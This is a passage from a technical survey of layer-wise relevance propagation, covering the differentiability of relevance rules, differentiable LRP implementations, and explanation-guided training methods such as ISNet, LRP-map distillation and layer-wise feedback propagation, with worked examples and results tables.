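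A small denominator can make a derivative useless even where the relevance has no jump. Take a neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and −2.99 and a fixed relevance of 1. Under LRP-0, the derivative of the first share with respect to the first weight is about −39,800, so a gradient step of ordinary size would greatly overshoot. With ε = 0.25, the derivative is about −51. The problem is smaller when the neuron's relevance shrinks along with its total, as it does if every layer uses LRP-0. Binder and colleagues note that LRP-γ can also have a divisor near zero if γ is too small. For their bounds on LRP-γ relevance, they assume that γ is above 1 and that the size of a neuron's summed negative contributions is less than √γ times the sum of its positive ones. With γ = 4, the negative contributions could total almost twice the positive ones in size.

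### The jump in RAP's shift

RAP also has a jump, which follows from the formula in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, not from an experiment. It comes from the equal shift, which spreads a surplus of 0.40 over four active neurons in the hidden-layer version of the four-neuron example. Neuron 4 has a weight of zero, so its activation can fall without affecting the output. The relevances stay the same as long as that activation is above zero, but when it reaches zero, the number of active neurons drops from 4 to 3.

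| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 4 just above zero | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 1 |
| Activation 4 at zero | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |

The jump in relevance can reach the pixels. Under the z+ rule, a neuron's relevance shrinks with its activation, so it has little left to pass down by the time it switches off. In RAP, however, neuron 4 still passes −0.10 to its inputs just before it switches off, and nothing afterwards. Differentiation does not capture this jump, because the number of active neurons has a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists.

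Each jump is small in a large layer. With the same surplus and 10,000 active neurons, the shift is 0.00004. When a neuron with no other relevance switches off, the layer's relevances change by a total of about 0.00008. The jumps are therefore unlikely to prevent training on RAP maps, but a procedure that switches many neurons on or off could change the map in ways not reflected in its gradients. Attribution guided factorization, the method of Gur and colleagues, also divides a surplus by the number of nonzero neurons, so its shift changes abruptly too.

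### Keeping the map inside the graph

The remaining obstacle is in the software. LRP programs such as Zennit modify the ordinary backward pass, an approach that *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes as efficient. By default, PyTorch's computation graph records only the forward pass, so the finished map is an array of plain numbers with no link to the weights. Adding a penalty on such a map to the classification loss changes the loss's value but not its gradient, so the penalty has no effect on training.

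A partial link is harder to detect because it gives a wrong derivative without an error message. The four-step procedure described earlier first computes s, the relevance of a neuron divided by its total, and holds it constant during the backward step. This doesn't affect the map, but it makes the derivative wrong if the programmer records the backward step and still holds s constant. In the example, s is 1/3, so the z+ relevance of neuron 1 appears to be 2w₁/3, with a derivative of 0.67 instead of the correct 1.56. To get the correct derivative, every quantity that depends on the weights, including the denominators, has to stay connected to them.

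Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, solved the problem by writing LRP as a separate block of differentiable operations, for networks that train on their own relevance maps. The block later grew to about 4,000 lines of code, because each type of network needed its own instructions. LRP-Flex, introduced in *Faster ISNet*, is about a tenth as long and works for any network whose hidden layers use only ReLUs as activation functions. It has four steps:

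1. Attach a hook, a small function that PyTorch calls during the backward pass, to every ReLU. The hook multiplies the signal by a / (a + ε).
2. Run the network forward and store each ReLU's output.
3. Ask PyTorch for the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the image. Because of the hooks, the result is a modified gradient.
4. Multiply it by the image to obtain the LRP-ε map.

If the four-neuron example describes a hidden neuron that feeds the logit with a weight of 1, and ε = 0.25, the hook multiplies the signal by 0.8. The modified gradient is then 0.8, 0.8, −1.6 and 0. Multiplying it by the activations gives 1.6, 0.8, −1.6 and 0, the same shares the LRP-ε formula gave earlier.

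To train on this map, the programmer must tell PyTorch to record step 3 and must switch the hooks off before computing the gradient of the loss. If the hooks stay on, the neuron in the example passes back only 80% of its true derivative. The network must not overwrite the stored ReLU outputs or use the same ReLU module twice. If batch normalisation is merged into a neighbouring layer, the merged weights must be recomputed at every training step because the scale and shift keep changing.

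DynamicLRP calculates relevance with its own operations, so it can run alongside backpropagation, as Lee and Millan Arias stress. For a loss to act on the relevance map, PyTorch would also have to record these operations, including those that reconstruct missing activations.

Adding a single relevance map to a training step is feasible, even though the loss gradient must be backpropagated through both the LRP calculation and the forward pass. The activations and intermediate relevances must stay in memory until this is done. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes about three, because the backward pass computes derivatives for both activations and weights. Computing the map adds about one unit and differentiating it adds about two more, so the step takes roughly twice as long.

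The number of maps matters more. The original system of Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli makes one map per class for every training image, to catch background features that affect the classification by lowering the scores of other classes. By the rough count above, a training step with 120 classes would require about 60 times as much computation as one with a single map. This agrees well with *Faster ISNet*, which estimates that training on 120 dog breeds would take about two months with the original system and about a day with versions that need only one or two maps per image.

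## Networks trained with relevance maps in the loss

Relevance maps can help correct a classifier's reliance on a copyright tag or a hospital's markings, as well as reveal it. The LRP rules are differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can penalise relevance in the wrong parts of the image, in the hope that the network learns to use other features.

### Dividing the loss by the tumour's share

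Šefčík and Benesova (2021), in *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification*, tried a simple penalty of this kind. Their network distinguished low-grade from high-grade brain tumours in MRI slices, but its relevance was scattered over the whole brain. They divided the cross-entropy by T, the tumour's share of the positive relevance:

L = cross-entropy / T

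For example, an image with a cross-entropy of 0.5 has a loss of 2 if the tumour holds a quarter of the relevance and a loss of 1 if it holds half. Squaring or cubing T makes the penalty stronger.

| Loss | Accuracy | Tumour's share, low-grade | Tumour's share, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Cross-entropy / T | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Cross-entropy / T² | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
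| Cross-entropy / T³ | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The tumour's share of the relevance rose with every increase in the penalty, but accuracy did not. With T², most of the relevance for high-grade tumours fell on the tumour, yet the network was no more accurate than before. The accuracy gain with the mildest penalty may be partly due to chance, since the dataset has only 336 labelled scans and the study gives a single figure for each loss.

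In a second experiment, Šefčík and Benesova trained an existing tumour classifier for 20 rounds with each loss. The new loss gave better accuracy in the early rounds, but final accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. They suggest that cross-entropy dominates later in training. The penalty also shrinks as cross-entropy approaches zero, because the formula then keeps the loss close to zero almost regardless of the relevance map.

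The study does not say whether derivatives pass through T. If they don't, dividing by T only gives more weight to images with poor maps, and nothing directly trains the network to move relevance towards the tumour.

### ISNet

Bassi and colleagues add the penalty to the classification loss instead, so it still has an effect when the network already classifies the training images correctly. Their implicit segmentation neural network (ISNet) minimises

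L = (1 − P) · L_class + P · L_map

where P, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Each training image needs a mask of the object, which a separate segmentation program can draw. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that bounding boxes can be enough to make a network focus on objects, even though they include some background. After training, ISNet needs neither masks nor maps and runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

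The map penalty takes four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel's relevance.
2. Divide the map by the average value on the object.
3. Summarise the values on the background in a single number, r.
4. Compute ln(1 + r), which is the form the penalty takes at its usual setting.

The 100-pixel image from the outline tests had 6 units of relevance on a 25-pixel object and 4 units on the background. If r is the average, it equals the outside-inside ratio of 0.22, and the penalty is 0.20. But an average can understate relevance concentrated on a small tag. If all 4 background units lay on one pixel, r would still be 0.22. ISNet therefore uses an average that gives the largest values more weight. If only the largest value counted, that single pixel would raise r to 16.7 and the penalty to 2.87.

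Dividing by the relevance on the object prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking the whole map. Another term keeps the object's total relevance within a fixed range, so the maps don't vanish or explode.

A classifier with one object pixel and one background pixel shows how the two losses act on the weights. Both pixels have a value and weight of 1, so the logit for the correct class is 2. The derivative of the logistic loss is −0.12 for both weights, so ordinary training would raise both. Under LRP-0, the pixels have equal relevance, so r is 1, and the derivative of the penalty is −0.50 for the object's weight and 0.50 for the background's. With P = 0.5, the combined derivatives are −0.31 and 0.19, so gradient descent raises the object's weight and lowers the background's.

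ISNet uses LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in every layer except the first, which uses z^B. LRP-ε also worked in the first layer, but z^B improved accuracy. Bassi and colleagues chose LRP-ε because it keeps negative evidence while damping the noise of LRP-0. In preliminary experiments, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ did not make networks resistant to background cues. Bassi and colleagues say LRP-γ failed because it ignores negative evidence, but this is only approximately true, and only when γ is large.

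### Removing and reversing the cue

To test ISNet, Bassi and colleagues added a square, triangle or circle to the background of each training image, with the shape depending on the class. They used 501 photographs of three dog breeds, 13,932 chest X-rays, and 30,000 faces with three attributes to recognise, such as smiling. They then tested the networks on images with the same shapes, without shapes, and with the shapes assigned to the wrong classes.

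The comparison included a pipeline in which one network erases the background and another classifies what is left. It also included right for the right reasons (RRR), which penalises the gradient on the background, and the guided attention inference network (GAIN), which penalises Grad-CAM maps. Each cell below gives the F1 score, averaged over the classes, with the cue present, removed and reversed. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right.

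| Network | Dogs | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.548 / 0.553 / 0.548 | 0.775 / 0.775 / 0.775 | 0.807 / 0.807 / 0.807 |
| ISNet with gradient × input | 0.550 / 0.545 / 0.545 | 0.542 / 0.544 / 0.417 | 0.496 / 0.499 / 0.503 |
| Erase, then classify | 0.519 / 0.519 / 0.518 | 0.618 / 0.619 / 0.618 | 0.794 / 0.794 / 0.794 |
| RRR | 0.851 / 0.548 / 0.299 | 0.464 / 0.458 / 0.426 | 0.794 / 0.770 / 0.557 |
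| GAIN | 0.935 / 0.445 / 0.100 | 0.410 / 0.306 / 0.219 | 0.886 / 0.773 / 0.633 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.926 / 0.419 / 0.071 | 0.775 / 0.434 / 0.195 | 0.974 / 0.641 / 0.398 |
| Ordinary classifier trained without the cue | – / 0.556 / – | – / 0.546 / – | – / 0.802 / – |

Of 201 dog photographs, the ordinary classifier recognised 192 with the cue present, 89 without it and 10 with it reversed. Guessing would get about 67 right, so the network was relying on the shapes used as the cue. The article's text gives the classifier's score without the cue as 0.546, but 89 correct answers fit the 0.419 in the table.

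ISNet's scores hardly changed when the cue was removed or reversed, and on dogs and faces they were close to those of a classifier trained without the cue. The gradient × input version matched ISNet on dogs, where both used VGG-19, but did much worse on X-rays and faces, where both used the 121-layer DenseNet. This supports using a nonzero ε, because gradient × input amounts to LRP with ε set to zero.

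On X-rays, ISNet scored 0.775, against 0.546 for the classifier trained without shapes. These images already contained a natural cue, because the training images for COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs came from different sources. A network could therefore partly identify the disease by recognising the hospital. Without planted shapes, on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training images, ISNet scored 0.773, the pipeline 0.645 and the ordinary classifier 0.546.

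Bassi and colleagues found a similar pattern for tuberculosis. On new X-rays from the training sources, the ordinary classifier scored above 0.985 and ISNet scored 0.974. On X-rays from another source, the ordinary classifier's score fell to 0.566 and ISNet's to 0.738. ISNet's score still fell a lot, perhaps because X-rays from different sources also differ inside the lungs, where the penalty has no effect.

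### Fewer maps per image

The original ISNet needs a map for every class, which makes training slow when there are many classes. In *Faster ISNet*, Bassi and colleagues describe three variants that need only one or two maps per image.

The Dual ISNet starts LRP from all the logits at once. Under LRP-ε, relevance from different logits can cancel out. A background pixel that adds 2 to one logit and subtracts 2 from another has a joint relevance of zero, although it widens the gap between the two logits by 4. The Dual ISNet therefore also penalises a joint z+ map, in which relevance cannot cancel out.

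The Selective ISNet makes one LRP-ε map, but explains a quantity that depends on all the logits:

η = ln(P_c / (1 − P_c))

It uses the class c with the lowest logit because that class rarely has a probability near 0.5, where η is close to zero and the map has little relevance to penalise.

The Stochastic ISNet computes a relevance map for one class drawn at random. The class with the highest logit has a 50% chance of being drawn, and the other classes share the remaining 50% equally. Over many images, the penalty covers both evidence for the highest-logit class and evidence against the others.

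The table shows results for handwritten digits with planted white pixels, images of 120 dog breeds with a planted number, and the COVID-19 X-rays without a planted cue. The score for the dog breeds is the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Network | Maps per image | Digits, cue reversed (accuracy) | Dogs, cue reversed (AUC) | X-rays, other hospitals (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0 | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.546 |
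| Original ISNet | One per class | 0.985 | – | 0.773 |
| Dual ISNet | 2 | 0.979 | 0.905 | 0.715 |
| Selective ISNet | 1 | 0.967 | 0.799 | 0.770 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 1 | 0.983 | 0.857 | 0.731 |

No variant was best on everything. The Selective and Stochastic ISNets had trouble with the 120 breeds, but also penalising background relevance in some hidden layers raised their AUCs to 0.900 and 0.885, respectively. A classifier trained on the dog images without the planted number reached only 0.809, so the masks probably also help by indicating where the dog is.

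With up to three classes, the original and the new versions train at about the same speed. With 30 classes, the new versions train 10 to 20 times as fast. For 1,000 classes, Bassi and colleagues estimate that training would take a year with the original and a day with one of the new versions.

### Learning from another network's maps

ISNet cannot prevent reliance on a cue that is on the object itself. If every "2" in the training data is red, the colour lies inside the mask, and the penalty does not apply to it. *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024), later retitled *Training with Explanations Alone*, replaces the mask with a teacher, a trained network that does not rely on the cue. A smaller student network learns to produce the same LRP-ε maps as the teacher. The teacher can be a large model such as CLIP, which learned from very varied images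 and text.

The loss is the difference between the teacher's map T and the student's map S, scaled by their sizes:

d = Σ_i |T_i − S_i| / √(Σ_i |T_i| · Σ_i |S_i|)

If three pixels have relevances of 3, 1 and 0 in the teacher's map and 2, 1 and 1 in the student's, the loss is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The procedure also compares shrunken copies of the maps, which are less noisy and easier to match. It chooses which class to explain in the same way as the Stochastic ISNet, so the student also learns from maps that explain why the teacher does not predict a class.

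A student network can learn from a loss on LRP maps alone, without a classification loss. On digits with misleading colours, a student trained this way was 98.2% accurate when the colours no longer matched the training data. A student that copied the teacher's hidden activations reached 92.1%. Invariant risk minimisation, which needs training data divided into groups where the misleading cue behaves differently, reached 60.2%. On COCO-on-Places, a dataset with misleading backgrounds, changing the backgrounds reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for the student trained on LRP maps, 15.1 for the student that copied activations and 52.1 for invariant risk minimisation.

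These results show that LRP maps can carry enough information to train a classifier. The results also depend on the teacher, because a student that matches a biased teacher's maps will learn the same bias.

### Better maps from an unchanged network

The main objection to all these methods is that a network may learn to produce good maps while still using the background, as has happened with other kinds of map. Grad-CAM assumes that each position in the last convolutional layer mainly carries information from the same position in the image. During training on the COVID-19 X-rays, GAIN learned to violate this assumption, so its Grad-CAM maps looked right even though background features still influenced its predictions. It scored 0.466 on other hospitals' images, below the ordinary classifier. On the 120 dog breeds, RRR avoided its constraint in a different way, by reducing its gradients everywhere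 instead of focusing on the dogs.

LRP follows relevance back to the pixels, which rules out a mismatch between hidden positions and pixels. Bassi and colleagues say this makes LRP immune to GAIN's failure, but rescaling a hidden neuron can still change an LRP-ε map. With ε = 0.01, shrinking a neuron's activation from 1 to 0.001 and enlarging its outgoing weights by the same factor cuts the share of relevance it passes on from 99% to 9%. In principle, this rescaling could remove most of a background cue's relevance from the map even though the network uses the cue as much as before.

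Another problem is that a relevance map describes only the current image. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1) for a background pixel x. If x is below 1 in every training image, the neuron stays off and the penalty does not affect it, but a brighter background can later switch it on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* addresses this for a gradient-based penalty by limiting the importance of irrelevant features throughout a neighbourhood of each training image.

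The tests with altered backgrounds are Bassi and colleagues' best answer to the objection, because they measure predictions instead of maps. If ISNet had still used the planted shapes without its LRP maps showing them, reversing the shapes should have lowered its score, as it did for GAIN in the first set of experiments. The tests are therefore good evidence that ISNet stopped using those shapes, but weaker evidence about cues that nobody planted or changed. GAIN also passed the reversal test on the 120 dog breeds, with an AUC of 0.803, but failed on the X-rays.

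A user who doesn't know the cue will also have difficulty choosing the strength of ISNet's penalty. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that this choice requires real or simulated images in which the cue no longer matches the class. Šefčík and Benesova did not alter the area around the tumours, so their maps do not establish that the network relied less on that area.

None of these experiments trained a network on RAP maps, and ISNet's loss would not suit such maps. In RAP, an active neuron with no influence has negative relevance, which can be passed down to background pixels. ISNet's loss uses the absolute value of relevance, so it would penalise these pixels even if the network had learned to ignore them. A loss for RAP would have to penalise only positive relevance on the background, and the jumps in RAP's shift would remain a problem.

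### Training by dividing a reward

Layer-wise feedback propagation (LFP) uses the LRP rules for a different purpose. Weber, Berend and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-wise Feedback Propagation*, do not try to control which pixels a network uses. They replace the backward pass of ordinary training. LFP gives each output neuron a reward for its part in the prediction, divides the reward among the lower neurons as LRP divides relevance, and strengthens or weakens each connection according to its share. For the weight from neuron i to neuron j, the change is

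Δw_ij = η · |w_ij| · a_i / z_j · r_j

where r_j is the reward of neuron j and η is the learning rate. The formula contains no derivative, so the reward can come from a measure that has none, such as a penalty for each wrong class that outscores the correct one.

In their main experiments, however, Weber and colleagues use a reward equal to the logit times the negative derivative of the cross-entropy. They prove that, with this reward and the LRP-0 rule, LFP in a ReLU network is gradient descent with each weight's step multiplied by that weight's absolute value. In the four-neuron example with label 1, the logit is 1 and the reward is 0.27. The table shows the changes before multiplication by the learning rate.

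| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Change under gradient descent | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Change under LFP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0 |

LFP changes large weights faster and never changes a weight of zero. Networks trained with it therefore end up with many weights near zero, and in most tests Weber and colleagues could remove more connections from these networks before accuracy fell.

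Across eight combinations of ReLU network and dataset, LFP's accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points below that of gradient descent to 1.3 points above it. With other activation functions, LFP is no longer equivalent to scaled gradient descent, and the results varied. It often worked with smooth variants of ReLU, but with tanh it reached only 20.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 51.1% for gradient descent.

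With sigmoid activations, LFP did no better than guessing. A sigmoid's output is positive even when its total input is negative, so the reward can push the weights in the wrong direction. Gradient descent also failed with sigmoids in the VGG networks, but it reached 71.2% with ResNet-18 on food photographs, where LFP reached 11.0%.

A step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, is a better test of training without derivatives, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. LFP at first failed with step functions because many neurons switched off permanently and no longer received reward. Adding noise to the activations largely solved this for two small digit-recognition networks, but training took 300 to 400 passes through the data.

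LFP worked better in spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and send pulses of 0 or 1. The usual training method replaces the step between 0 and 1 with a smooth function during the backward pass, which LFP does not need to do. LFP's best accuracy on digits was slightly lower than the usual method's, but on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 it overtook that method after a few passes through the training data in both of the larger networks tested.
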